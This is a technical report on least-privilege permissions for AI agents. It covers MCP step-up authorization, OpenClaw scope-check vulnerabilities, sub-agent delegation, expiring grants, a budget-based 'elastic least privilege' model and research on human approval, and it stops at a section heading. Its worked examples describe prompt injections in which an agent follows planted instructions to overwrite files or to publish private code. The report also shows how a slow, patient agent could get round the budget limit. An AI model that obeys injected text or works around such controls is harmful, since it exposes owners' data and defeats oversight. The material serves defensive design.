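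The client then sends the user back to the authorization server. After a suitable login, the client receives a new token that records when and how the user logged in, and it retries the purchase. If the user can't meet the requirement, the authorization server should return an error instead of another weak token. Otherwise the client could keep fetching tokens that the shop will reject.

The login time matters because a token can remain valid long after the user has walked away. In Bertocci and Campbell's sample token, the server issued the token two seconds after the user logged in, and the token lasts 2,800 seconds (about 47 minutes). Renewing the token doesn't change the recorded login time. A shop that wants proof of a recent login therefore has to check that time rather than rely on the token's validity. Even a recent login shows only that the user was there, and they may still have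 misunderstood the purchase.

### One exchange, message by message

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has used incremental authorization since November 2025, according to its change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The current version of the protocol dates from July 2026. Its rules affect many agents. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of the protocol's software kits a month.

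Suppose a user asks an agent to read a report in an online file store and then save a corrected copy. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification uses two sample scopes that fit this case, `files:read` and `files:write`. In slightly simplified form, the exchange runs as follows:

| | From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client | File server | A request without a token |
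| 2 | File server | Client | Refusal (code 401). The client needs `files:read`, and can look up the right authorization server at a given address |
| 3 | Client | Authorization server, through the user's browser | A request for `files:read` at this file server |
| 4 | Authorization server | Client | A token with `files:read`, once the user consents |
| 5 | Client | File server | "Read the report", with the token |
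| 6 | File server | Client | The report |
| 7 | Client | File server | "Save the corrected copy", with the same token |
| 8 | File server | Client | Refusal (code 403) with the error "insufficient_scope". The missing scope is `files:write` |
| 9 | Client | Authorization server, through the user's browser | A request for `files:read` and `files:write` |
| 10 | Authorization server | Client | A new token with both scopes, once the user consents |
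| 11 | Client | File server | "Save the corrected copy", with the new token |
| 12 | File server | Client | Confirmation |

In message 8, the file server specifies the missing scope, so neither the model nor the user has to guess. If an operation needs several scopes, the server should list them all at once to spare the user a series of consent pages. The client should also stop after a few failed attempts, because if an agent can repeat a request without limit, a user in a hurry may eventually approve it.

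If the report contains an injected instruction to overwrite every file in the store, the agent's call produces the same refusal and consent page as a legitimate call would. None of the messages includes the task, and the scope `files:write` might cover one file or thousands, so the client or the tool gateway has to show the approver the task and the exact call.

In message 9, the client asks for the scopes it requested before as well as the new one, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The Agentic AI Foundation says this rule helps long-running tasks, which may need more permissions as new information turns up. But the token also gains permissions with every step, so after an afternoon's work the agent may no longer pass the Rule of Two.

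Bertocci and Campbell describe an alternative for their own protocol, in which the old token is kept alongside the new one and either can be chosen for each call. An agent could then read strangers' text with a read-only token and use the stronger one only for the save. This is closer to least privilege, but only if a credential broker chooses the token, because the weaker token offers no protection if the agent can pick either.

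The protocol's name for messages 8 to 12, "step-up authorization", is easy to confuse with step-up authentication. WorkOS, which sells login services, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the call goes ahead. MCP has no standard message for the server to ask first for proof that the user is still there. WorkOS sells such checks and so has an interest in pointing this out, but the specification supports its description, because the step-up procedure deals only with scopes.

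Some tool servers never take part in this exchange, because authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The MCP specification advises against using it for servers that communicate with the client through a local program's input and output. Those servers get their credentials from their environment, such as a setting on the laptop. To start them with limited permissions, the owner has to restrict the credential itself.

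Client software may also lag behind the specification. WunderGraph, a software company, tried the official example client with a separate scope for each tool and reported that step-up authorization wasn't yet solved. A team can test its own client by giving it a read-only token and attempting a write. The client should request the missing scope once and stop cleanly if the user refuses.

### An approver cannot give more than it may give

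In the exchange above, the user decides about access to the user's own files. In a company or on a shared system, the approver may be a colleague, a manager or a program, and then someone has to check the approver's authority as well. Write R for the requested permissions and G(a) for the permissions that approver a may give. The system should accept the approval only if

R ⊆ G(a)

which means that everything in the request is something this approver may give. In the simplest systems, G(a) is whatever the approver holds. Larger organisations often separate the two. A payroll manager may be able to read salaries without being entitled to show them to anyone else, and an administrator may assign access to the payroll folder without being able to open it.

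If the system skips this check, the right to approve becomes as powerful as the strongest permission anyone can request. For example, a receptionist who may admit new devices could admit one with full control of the system. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same issue about O'Hara, whose real access depends on what he can change as well as what he can open.

The comparison must account for scopes that include other scopes. If `write` includes `read`, an approver with `write` should be able to approve `read`, even though the names differ. The approval must also stay within the newcomer's ceiling, since an approver with every permission could otherwise exceed it by mistake.

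### How OpenClaw's pairing check failed

OpenClaw is an agent platform whose central program, the Gateway, accepts connections from phones, computers and other devices. A new device waits until someone approves its *pairing*. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* lists the scopes that a controlling device can hold. They include `operator.read`, `operator.write`, `operator.pairing` for managing devices, and `operator.admin`, which covers all the others.

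In OpenClaw, a person with pairing rights can approve another controlling device, but can give it only scopes they already hold. If a paired device later asks for more, OpenClaw keeps the old approval in force and creates a new request, so the approver can compare the requested access with the approved access. Devices that carry out commands for the agent, called *nodes*, need an approver with more rights when their commands are riskier. Pairing rights are enough to approve a node with no commands, but a node that can run programs needs an administrator's approval.

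In 2026 the software repeatedly failed to apply these rules. OSV's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq* (2026), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes the first of two closely related cases. The Gateway checked that the approver had pairing rights, but didn't compare the requested scopes with the approver's own. Someone with only pairing rights could therefore give a device administrator rights. In version 2026.3.22, the approval function received the approver's scopes and refused any request that exceeded them.

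Five days after that record appeared, GCVE's *GHSA-HC5H-PMR3-3497* (2026) reported that the fault had returned on a second path. OpenClaw also lets people approve devices with a chat command, `/pair approve`, which called the same approval function but didn't pass on the approver's scopes. OSV's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026) rates the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and version 2026.3.28 fixed it.

In *When /pair approve Bypasses the Scope Guard*, Wu Long explains why the repaired function didn't stop this. The approver's scopes were an optional input, and the function compared them with the request only if it received them. The chat command checked only that the person had some pairing right and didn't pass their scopes to the function, which then treated the caller as trusted. Fail-safe defaults would require the function to refuse when it doesn't know who is approving.

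According to Wu Long, the approval function already had tests for the scope check. They couldn't catch the fault, because the function behaved correctly whenever it received the scopes. A useful test would have started where a user starts, with the chat command, and looked at what the new device could do afterwards. It would have covered cases like these:

| Approver's scopes | Scopes the new device requests | Correct result |
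|---|---|---|
| Pairing and read | Read | Approve |
| Pairing and read | Write | Refuse |
| Pairing | Admin | Refuse |
| Admin | Admin | Approve |
| Unknown or missing | Read | Refuse |
| Pairing | None listed, but the device's old token has admin | Refuse |

The team should run the same cases on every path that can create or widen access, including any added later. OpenClaw's page lists six scopes, which allow 64 combinations for the approver and 64 for the request. That makes 4,096 pairs for each path, few enough for a program to test them all. Making the approver's scopes a required input would also help, because a programmer who forgot them would get an error at once.

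Other records from 2026 show how many paths there were:

- GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) had already described a similar fault in replacing a device's token. Someone with only pairing rights could obtain an administrator's token for a device with administrator approval.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-33577* (2026) covers the same missing comparison in the approval of nodes.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-42426* (2026) reports that node approval accepted the general write scope where it should have required pairing rights. A test of the requested scopes alone would miss this, because the person shouldn't have been able to approve anything.
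- OSV's *CVE-2026-53852* (2026) describes a device that could regain broader access by pairing again with an empty list of scopes. OSV rates this one low.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62218* (2026), published in July by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that device approval let less trusted callers get around the checks on roles.

OpenClaw now requires an administrator to approve any device role other than the controlling one, according to one version of its *Operator scopes* page. Another version gives the rules for scopes without that requirement. Rules for scopes are incomplete if a device can gain power through its role instead.

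These flaws matter most where people or devices with different rights share a Gateway. They matter less to a single owner who approves every device, because that owner already has full control. OpenClaw warns that its scopes are a guardrail among trusted operators and don't isolate hostile users. Anyone who logs in with the Gateway's shared password counts as a trusted operator, and on some connections receives the full default set of scopes even after asking for fewer. OpenClaw recommends separate Gateways for people who don't trust each other.

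### Agents that start other agents

An agent can divide a large job among helpers, known as *sub-agents*. When it gives one of them access, it acts as an approver, so the same rule applies. With P₀ for the user's permissions, P₁ for the main agent's and P₂ for the sub-agent's, the intersection rule for delegation becomes

P₀ ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂

Each further sub-agent adds another set, so access can shrink along the chain but never grow.

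For example, Dana, the accountant, has an agent that can read the Invoices and Suppliers folders on her behalf. The agent starts a sub-agent to add up the invoices and lets it read only Invoices. If the sub-agent finds a bill from an unfamiliar company, the main agent can give it access to Suppliers. The main agent can't give it access to Payroll, because it doesn't have that access itself. Even though Dana can read Payroll, whoever is responsible for the main agent's permissions would have to change them first.

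Surapani and colleagues point out that the chain can also branch and merge. Suppose one agent is allowed to read contracts, another is allowed to email outsiders, and both use the same sub-agent. If the sub-agent holds both permissions, it can email a contract to an outsider, which neither agent could do alone. The sub-agent should have a separate credential and a separate working memory for each job.

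#### Credentials that can only shrink

An agent that wants to pass on a narrower version of an ordinary OAuth token usually has to ask the authorization server for one. Some other credentials let the holder narrow them without asking anyone. The classic example is the *macaroon*, which researchers, most of them at Google, introduced in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

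The file service creates the first code with a secret key k. The agent then adds two restrictions, each time using the previous code as the key:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "Invoices folder only")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "reading only")

The agent gives the sub-agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. The sub-agent can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the key. It can't remove "reading only" because that would require s₁, which it doesn't have. When the sub-agent tries to open a file, the service recalculates the codes starting from k and compares the last one with the one the sub-agent sent. It also checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

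Macaroons suit agents that start many short-lived helpers, because narrowing one takes a single calculation and no extra messages. But the service has to understand each restriction and reject any macaroon with a restriction it doesn't recognise. A thief who copies a macaroon can use it within its limits. A misled agent could also hand over its own, broader macaroon, so the software that runs the agent should do the narrowing and keep the credentials away from the model.

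### The confused deputy

Narrowing limits each agent's permissions, but an agent can still misuse the ones it legitimately has. One case is the confused deputy, such as the shared agent that opens a folder for someone who isn't allowed to open it. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler could write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one of them chose the billing file in that directory. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so it overwrote the billing records.

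The operating system checked which program was writing but not who had chosen the file. OpenClaw's chat command had a similar fault because the approval function used the Gateway's authority without checking whether the person who typed the command had that authority.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious client can exploit consent that a user gave for a different client. Some MCP servers act as proxies, which connect many clients to another company's service under one fixed identity. After a user consents once, that service may store the answer and skip the question next time, even if the request comes from a different client using the same proxy. To prevent this, the proxy needs to obtain consent for each client separately.

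A related risk is that a dishonest server could take the token a user gave it and present it to another server that doesn't check which server the token was meant for. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security rules therefore require each server to verify that a token was meant for it.

Surapani and colleagues also treat prompt injection as a kind of confused deputy problem, in which an agent acts on text from a web page or an email with the user's authority. They recommend keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of text came from. In Dana's case, the first record would confirm that her agent may send email for her. The second would show that the idea of sending the invoices to a new address came from an attachment, not from Dana.

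The second record is especially useful for deciding on grants. If a request for more permissions follows from the user's own words, a routine check may be enough. If it follows from a stranger's text, the system can send it to a person for review. This slows some work, because many legitimate tasks also begin with an email.

### Approval by a person, a policy or another model

| Approver | What it suits | Example | Main weakness |
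|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | Frequent requests that a rule can describe completely | Read access to the repository the user named | Can't judge a purpose that nobody foresaw |
| Another model | Frequent requests whose fit with the task depends on meaning | Opening the supplier list to check an odd invoice | The text it reads can mislead it |
| Person | Rare requests with serious or lasting effects | Write access to public code | May be absent, hurried or poorly informed |

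A fixed policy should come first because it gives the same result every time. It should also set the ceiling on permissions, since some requests should fail whoever is on duty. The log should identify the policy's author and version, so that somebody remains answerable for the grant.

A model can handle requests that no simple rule covers. For example, it may recognise that matching an invoice requires the supplier's address. It should be able to grant only minor permissions, such as reading a few low-risk folders, to limit the effect of a mistake. It is safer to let the model refuse a request or pass it to a person, but never approve one. A misled model then can't add permissions, but people will have more requests to review and may read each one less carefully.

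A person is the best approver when the decision depends on something outside the system, such as whether the company wants to publish a piece of code. That person needs to know the task and have the authority to grant the permission. Nobody may be available when a job runs at night, so the job should stop and leave the request for the morning. MCP allows a client that acts on its own behalf to abort immediately after a refusal.

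An agent must not be able to approve its own request. The MCP exchange asks for consent on a web page, so an agent that operates a browser and is logged in as its user might press the button itself. Approval should therefore happen somewhere the agent can't control, such as on the user's phone. Step-up authentication can help if it requires a fingerprint or a hardware key, which the agent can't supply.

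## Making extra permissions expire

When an approver gives the GitHub agent write access to repair a failing build, the agent may need it for only ten minutes. If the grant has no end date, the agent still has write access the next morning, when it goes back to summarising strangers' issues. The extra permission has become part of the agent's baseline, and the agent can now change code while it reads strangers' text, though nobody decided on either change.

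People seldom notice a leftover permission, because it doesn't break anything. The approver who remembers why the agent has it gains little by removing it and may get the blame if something stops working. A later administrator who finds it can't tell whether the agent still needs it, and so leaves it in place. *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control* (Salim, Reid and colleagues, 2013) cites research in which administrators forgot to remove permissions they had meant to be temporary. Microsoft warns of a similar habit with AI agents, in which teams give a pilot project an owner's or administrator's role to get it running and don't narrow the role once the agent works.

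If a permission expires while the agent still needs it, the work stops and someone complains, so the missed renewal gets noticed. A forgotten permission with no end date causes no visible problem until an intruder or a prompt injection uses it. The same argument supports fail-safe defaults.

### Four simple remedies

*Just-in-time elevation* adds a permission when the work needs it and removes it when the work is done. Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity stable and limiting how long the role, token or approval lasts. A new identity for every task would make the agent harder to manage over its lifetime. A job that crashes may never report that it has finished, so the elevation also needs a time limit.

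*Short-lived tokens* contain an expiry time, after which the service refuses them even if every other control has failed. For example, Parkinson and colleagues note that GitHub can issue tokens to apps that expire after one hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. But client software can often renew an expired token without asking anyone, which makes the grant permanent unless the authorization server refuses renewal after a fixed time.

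*Single-use approval* covers one call with its exact arguments, so it leaves no permission for a later prompt injection to exploit. It requires a decision for every call, which is reasonable for a bank transfer but tiresome for a repair that changes twenty files.

The fourth remedy is to remove permissions that are no longer used, which Android phones do automatically. Since Android 11, the system has withdrawn an app's access to features and data such as the camera, microphone, contacts and location if the user hasn't opened the app for at least three months, according to 9to5Google. *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang, 2021) announced that Google would extend the feature to phones running Android 6 to 10, starting in December 2021.

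The reset is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later, though users can turn it on for older ones. Some apps that companies use to manage phones are exempt, as are permissions fixed by company policy. A developer whose app works mainly in the background can ask the user to turn the reset off, because such an app may look unused while it is working.

This works well on phones because nobody has to remember to remove permissions, and a mistaken removal is easy to fix when the user next opens the app. But Android checks whether the user has opened the app, not whether the app has used each permission, so an app that someone opens daily can keep a microphone permission it never needs. An agent that works every day would likewise never have its permissions reset, so an organisation would have to track the use of each permission separately. Three months is also far too long to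 keep write access that the agent needed for ten minutes.

| Remedy | What ends the access | Best use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just-in-time elevation | The end of the job, or a time limit | Jobs with a clear start and finish | Jobs that never report their end |
| Short-lived token | The end time in the token | Most calls to online services | Automatic renewal |
| Single-use approval | The call itself | Payments, deletions and publication | Too many decisions for long jobs |
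| Removal after disuse | A period without activity | Forgotten apps and agents | Anything still in regular use |

For most agents, the best default is a short-lived token with a firm limit on renewal, plus single-use approval for irreversible actions. However, none of the four remedies limits how many permissions an agent can hold at once. An agent with 30 short leases may be more dangerous than an agent with one long lease, and a system that checks each request separately won't detect the difference.

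### Charging people for access

One way to limit the total is to charge for access from a fixed budget. Researchers first developed this idea for human users. *MarketNet*, an early system, used prices and budgets to limit how much of a computer network an attacker could reach. In December 2004, JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed a similar scheme for classified documents.

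Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) describes the problem JASON wanted to solve, which was that the rules were so restrictive that people avoided them. Military users in Iraq, for example, treated images from Predator drones as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures. JASON proposed that the government decide how many secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, and then allow sharing to increase until the risk reached that level.

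Employees would spend risk tokens to get access. Parkinson and colleagues explain that one token would represent the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on a screen for one day. Riskier access would require more tokens. The Washington Times (2004) quoted JASON's view that showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, so an employee could save tokens by choosing the screen. Each employee's supply might refill once a year.

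In *Trading in Risk*, IBM researchers Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) proposed letting employees buy and sell the tokens. They built on IBM's Fuzzy MLS scheme, which allows low-risk requests, refuses high-risk ones, and can charge for those in between. In their simulations, a market produced more benefit for a given amount of risk than other ways of distributing the tokens.

Salim and colleagues designed the most complete of these schemes, with hospitals as their main example. Rigid permission lists work badly there because nobody can predict which records a doctor will need in an emergency. The researchers cite a study of eight Norwegian hospitals where staff could override a refusal, and did so too often for anyone to realistically check for misuse. Overrides accounted for 17 percent of all record accesses, and in one month staff used them to open 54 percent of the active records.

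In the scheme, a hospital gives each employee a budget for a fixed period. Access that belongs to the employee's role has a normal price, and other access costs several times more. In one example, an intern called Bob has 200 units for a week and pays 35 to perform a task outside his role. He can deal with an emergency without waiting for an administrator, but he can perform that task at most five times that week. The same limit applies to a thief who has stolen Bob's password.

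#### Why these schemes met resistance

One objection is that nobody knows the right prices. Molloy and colleagues replied that every access control system depends on guesses about risk, and that theirs at least makes the guesses explicit. They added that the number of tokens limits the total risk even if individual prices are wrong. But it limits only risk as measured in tokens, so an employee can do a great deal of harm within the budget if a damaging document is priced too low.

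Security specialists also lose the assurance they get under ordinary rules from checking whether a particular employee may open a particular file, because in a priced system any employee with enough tokens usually can. In a market for tokens, employees could also hoard them, or a foreign intelligence service could pay someone to buy them.

Salim and colleagues also feared that some employees would avoid opening records they needed, in case something more urgent came up later. Others might spend whatever they had left just before the period ended, to avoid losing it. Employees would also have to think about prices while doing their jobs, and administrators would have to set a cost for every task. Salim and colleagues had not tested how people would behave, and called for an empirical study.

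*Optimal budget allocation in budget-based access control* notes that earlier work focused on how to add a budget and paid less attention to how large it should be. JASON's proposal also faced an institutional obstacle. Secrecy News observed that JASON hadn't considered how the existing classification system served the political and bureaucratic interests of the agencies that ran it.

Some of these objections are weaker for AI agents. An agent's software can show it how much of the budget each action would use without interrupting a person, and a budget that refills continuously removes the reason to rush to spend it. But Salim and colleagues relied partly on employees' fear that running out early would lead to an audit. An agent has no such fear, so the system must enforce the limit when the budget runs out.

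### The elastic least privilege model

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed a model for AI agents that combines leases with a budget. The model, which is only a design, adds an *envelope* to the baseline and the ceiling. The envelope is the most the agent may receive without a change of policy, and the agent's owner sets it in advance. The organisation's security staff set the ceiling, which no budget can override. Permissions in the baseline don't use any of the budget.

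The agent can request permissions beyond the baseline, but within the envelope, from an *issuer*, the program that hands out credentials. Each grant covers one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to one repository, and lasts for a limited time. More powerful permissions have shorter leases. In the example settings, a read lease can last up to 60 minutes and a write lease up to 20.

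Each grant also uses up part of the budget for as long as the agent holds it. The total charge per minute, called the cost rate, is

ρ = s × Σ h(g) · w(g)

where the sum covers every grant g that the agent holds above its baseline. The three terms have the following meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example values |
|---|---|---|
| w(g) | The power of the grant, meaning how much it lets the agent change | Read 1, write 3, administer 9 |
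| h(g) | A weight for repeated requests | 1 if there were no earlier requests, and more after a burst |
| s | A multiplier for closeness to the ceiling | 1, 1.5 or 3 |

To find s, the issuer looks at each forbidden combination in the ceiling. One of them is the Rule of Two's combination of untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to change or send something. If φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already contains, using the highest share if there are several combinations, then

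s = 1 / (1 − φ)

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. With two, s is 3. With all three, s would be infinite, but the issuer refuses the request when it checks the ceiling, before it calculates any cost.

A session keeps its properties after a lease ends, because the agent's working text may still contain what it read. An agent that reads private code and then gives up the permission still can't publish in that session. It can't clear the properties by requesting a new session, because only a task from the owner starts one.

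The weight for repeated requests is

h(g) = 1 + λ · Σ 2^(−aⱼ/T)

where aⱼ is the age of earlier request j in minutes. The example uses λ = 0.25 and T = 30 minutes, so each earlier request adds a quarter to the weight, and that quarter halves every half hour. Refused requests count too. The issuer fixes the weight when it makes the grant.

The multiplier applies to everything the agent holds above its baseline, so a new grant that brings the session closer to the ceiling also raises the price of the existing grants. An agent therefore can't save money by collecting a dangerous combination in small steps. Power doesn't measure confidentiality, so reading a private repository has the same power as reading a public one. The sensitivity of the private code affects the price through s.

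In the example, the budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. The issuer makes a new grant only if the budget, without refilling, could cover all the permissions the agent would then hold for another ten minutes. Otherwise, the request goes to the owner. If the owner approves it, the agent gets extra credit that it can use only for the approved permissions, in that session and task.

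A grant ends when its lease expires, when the agent gives it up, or when the budget reaches zero. In the last case, the issuer withdraws every elevated permission at once, without needing the agent's cooperation.

#### First example: repairing a build

In the example, an agent works for someone who owns 48 private repositories, maintains one public repository, and contributes to another. The baseline lets the agent read issues in the two public repositories. Since strangers write some of those issues, the session already contains untrusted text, and s starts at 1.5.

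At minute 40, the owner asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository. The agent requests permission to read the code. Six minutes later, it has found the fault and requests write access, which adds a second property and raises s to 3. The earlier request raises the weight on the write grant to about 1.22. At minute 52, the agent finishes and gives up both permissions.

| Minutes | Access above the baseline | Cost per minute | Total |
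|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 46 | Read | 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 | 9 |
| 46 to 52 | Read and write | 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3) ≈ 14 | 84 |
| Whole task | | | 93 |

If the agent had requested both permissions at the start for 20 minutes, it would have used 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 240 in all. It would also have held write access for 20 minutes instead of 6.

The difference is 147 units, mostly from releasing the permissions early. An agent that requested both permissions at minute 40 and released them at minute 52 would have been charged 144 units, so early release saves 96 units and reading first saves the other 51. An agent that ignored these charges would lose both savings, although its leases would still expire.

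Parkinson and colleagues propose showing the agent the cost of each possible action and the ongoing cost of its unused permissions. They have not established that agents would respond, and the labelling experiment suggests that such information helps but isn't enough by itself to restrain an agent.

#### Second example: an injected instruction

At minute 90, the agent starts to summarise issues in the other public repository. One issue contains an instruction to collect and publish the owner's private code, and the agent follows it.

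From minute 92, the agent requests read access to another private repository each minute. The session now contains untrusted text and sensitive data, so s is 3. The first request has a weight of 1.16, because the build repair's requests still count a little, and uses about 3.5 units a minute. By the eighth request, the weight has risen to 2.97, and the agent is using 49.3 units a minute for all eight repositories.

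At minute 96, the agent tries to open a pull request, a proposed change that would put the private code in the public repository. This would add the third property, so the issuer refuses it regardless of the size of the budget.

The agent requests a ninth private repository at minute 100. By the formulas above, about 450 units remain, but ten minutes with nine repositories would use nearly 590. The issuer sends the request to the owner and adds the agent's next 21 requests to the same message. The owner can then see that an agent whose job is to summarise issues has requested 22 more private repositories.

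Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight repositories. It had held access to each for 11 to 18 minutes, and each lease had more than 40 minutes left. At minute 125, the agent tries again to publish. The issuer refuses again because the session has contained private code, even though the agent no longer has permission to read any.

The ceiling prevents the agent from publishing, and the budget limits how long it can read. If the owner had set only the budget, the agent could have published the first repository within minutes of opening it.

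Both examples come from a short simulation. Parkinson and colleagues scripted the agent's actions and chose settings that would make the model's behaviour visible. The results are therefore a worked calculation, and do not show that real agents would finish their jobs on this budget or that real attackers would behave so noisily.

### How much exposure the budget allows

The budget limits an agent's total exposure, whatever the agent does. Exposure is the power of each elevated grant multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it. Read access to one private repository for 60 minutes counts as 60, and so does write access to one for 20 minutes, because write access is treated as three times as powerful.

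Take a period of t minutes. Let b₀ be the budget at the start, r the refill rate, and Δ the extra credit that the owner approves during the period. The limit follows in three steps:

1. The agent can spend at most b₀ + r·t + Δ, because the budget never goes below zero.
2. The multiplier s and the weights h are never less than 1, so the charge in each minute is at least the total power of the elevated grants.
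3. Total exposure therefore can't exceed total spending.

In a formula,

exposure ≤ b₀ + r·t + Δ

With a full budget and no extra credit, the example settings allow a total exposure of at most 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 in an hour, enough to read 15 repositories for the whole hour if s and h stay at 1. The injected agent's exposure in those 18 minutes was a little under 120, against a limit of about 690, because the agent was close to the ceiling and kept repeating its requests.

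Salim and colleagues had already derived a budget limit for people. Parkinson and colleagues credit them and restate the limit for permissions held over time. It depends on four assumptions:

- Every route by which the agent can act goes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself respects the ceiling.
- Someone has labelled untrusted text, sensitive data and outside channels correctly.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them earlier within a known delay.

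Parkinson and colleagues consider the first assumption the most demanding. If a tool server keeps an old token, the agent may be able to use permissions that the issuer never counted. The third assumption matters mainly for the ceiling, because a mislabeled tool could let the agent publish private code.

Even if all four hold, the calculation limits exposure but not harm. An agent can copy a password in a second, and a thief can use it for months. The budget also does little to stop a patient attacker. Suppose an injected agent reads one private repository for a minute, gives up the permission, and waits half an hour before reading the next. By the same formulas, each repository uses at most 3.75 units, which is less than the budget regains in that minute. The agent could read all 48 private repositories in a little over 24 hours without running short or triggering a message to the owner.

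The owner can prevent this by setting a narrower envelope. An agent that summarises public issues doesn't need access to 48 private repositories, and the model doesn't require the owner to offer them. For permissions whose misuse is irreversible, Parkinson and colleagues recommend either the ceiling or approval for each use.

A budget also creates new problems. An agent compromised by prompt injection can use it up and block the owner's real work. If the budget is too small, the agent will keep interrupting its owner, and if it is too large, it will hardly limit anything. Showing how much of the budget each resource uses can also help an attacker, because a resource that uses an unusually large amount is probably sensitive.

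An organisation can adopt only parts of the model. Leases and a permission ceiling based on what the session has read give most of the protection in the second example, and neither depends on judging correctly how much of a budget each request should use. A budget is worth adding when an agent makes many requests too small for a person to review.

### Taking access back

An administrator sometimes has to end access before a lease expires, for example after discovering a prompt injection. Access may continue for a while after the lease expires or the administrator revokes it.

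The delay in withdrawing a permission often comes from how services check tokens. Some services check every request with the issuer, so a withdrawal takes effect almost at once. Others save time by checking only the token's signature and expiry time, or by reusing an earlier answer from the issuer. These services may keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires.

The GitHub tokens mentioned above last for an hour, while the model's write lease lasts for 20 minutes at most. If the agent holds the token itself, it could keep writing for another 40 minutes unless the issuer revokes the token. A tool gateway can prevent this by keeping the token and refusing to attach it to any request after the lease ends.

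When a permission ends, a service may still finish a request the agent has already sent, such as one to delete a thousand files. Parkinson and colleagues therefore add an allowance to their exposure limit for whatever the agent can hold during the revocation delay. They don't estimate the delay, which a prototype would have to measure. In the second example, the agent could keep reading eight private repositories for as long as the delay lasted.

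Revoking a permission doesn't erase what the agent has already read. The administrator should end the session and delete the agent's working text, saved memory and cached files, or the agent may use the material in its next task. If the agent read a password or an access key, someone has to replace it. If the agent passed the material to another agent or an outside service, the administrator has to trace it there, because the issuer's records cover only its own agents.

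Microsoft advises teams to test revocation as they would any other feature. The test should include disabling the agent, replacing its credentials, and undoing typical mistakes such as a flood of unwanted support tickets. A team can rehearse a shutdown with harmless data as follows:

1. Start a long job that uses an elevated permission and at least one sub-agent.
2. Disable the agent's identity in the middle of the job, and note the time.
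3. Try each of the agent's tokens directly against the service it was for, and keep trying until the service refuses it. The longest wait is the revocation delay.
4. Look for changes that arrived after the shutdown, including those from sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
5. Undo the changes and replace the credentials, using only the instructions that would be available in a real emergency.
6. Restart the agent and check that it has its baseline and nothing more.

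The third step has to bypass the gateway, because a test through the gateway measures only how quickly it stops forwarding requests and would miss a copy of the token that still works elsewhere. The team should then compare the longest delay with the damage the agent could do in that time. If a tool can empty a bank account in ten seconds and revocation takes two minutes, a shorter lease won't help, so each payment needs its own approval.

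## Making human approval a real check

Requiring approval protects the owner only if the approver reads and judges each request. Someone who presses "allow" without reading gives no more protection than a program that grants everything, yet the log records each grant as a human decision. Starting with few permissions makes careless approval more likely, because the agent has to ask more often and the approver learns from each harmless request that agreeing is safe.

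### What phone users noticed and understood

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept them all or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied this screen through an internet survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers watched people install a coupon app, then asked them to describe the page they had just left. Of 24 participants, 4 had looked at the permissions, 10 hadn't looked but knew about them, and 10 didn't know that the page listed any.

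Few people understood the list either. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only 8 of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one, though about half of the answers were at least partly right. The layout may also have misled people. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, almost as many as the 30 who knew it let the app make calls.

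Of the ten laboratory participants who knew about the permissions but hadn't looked at them, three said they used to look but had stopped. About 90 percent of apps came with a permission warning, so users could learn little about a particular app from seeing one. The warnings still helped some people, as a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

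In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) asked what people would refuse if they could see how apps used their permissions. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million permission requests. Afterwards they showed each person screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 of these requests, or 35 percent, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. For 79 of the 149, participants thought the app didn't need the permission to do its job.

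People gave these answers in a laboratory, and they may refuse less when they're busy. But the answers show that accepting a list of permissions at installation isn't the same as agreeing to everything the app later does.

Asking about every use wasn't practical, because apps requested the 12 permissions in the study 213 times an hour for each user. Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected asking only the first time. Three quarters of all requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, so someone who let a map app see their location while using it would also have let it do so while the phone was in their pocket. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), a follow-up with 131 people and 4,224 prompts, confirmed that people's willingness to allow a request depended on whether the app was visible.

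### What a 93 percent approval rate shows

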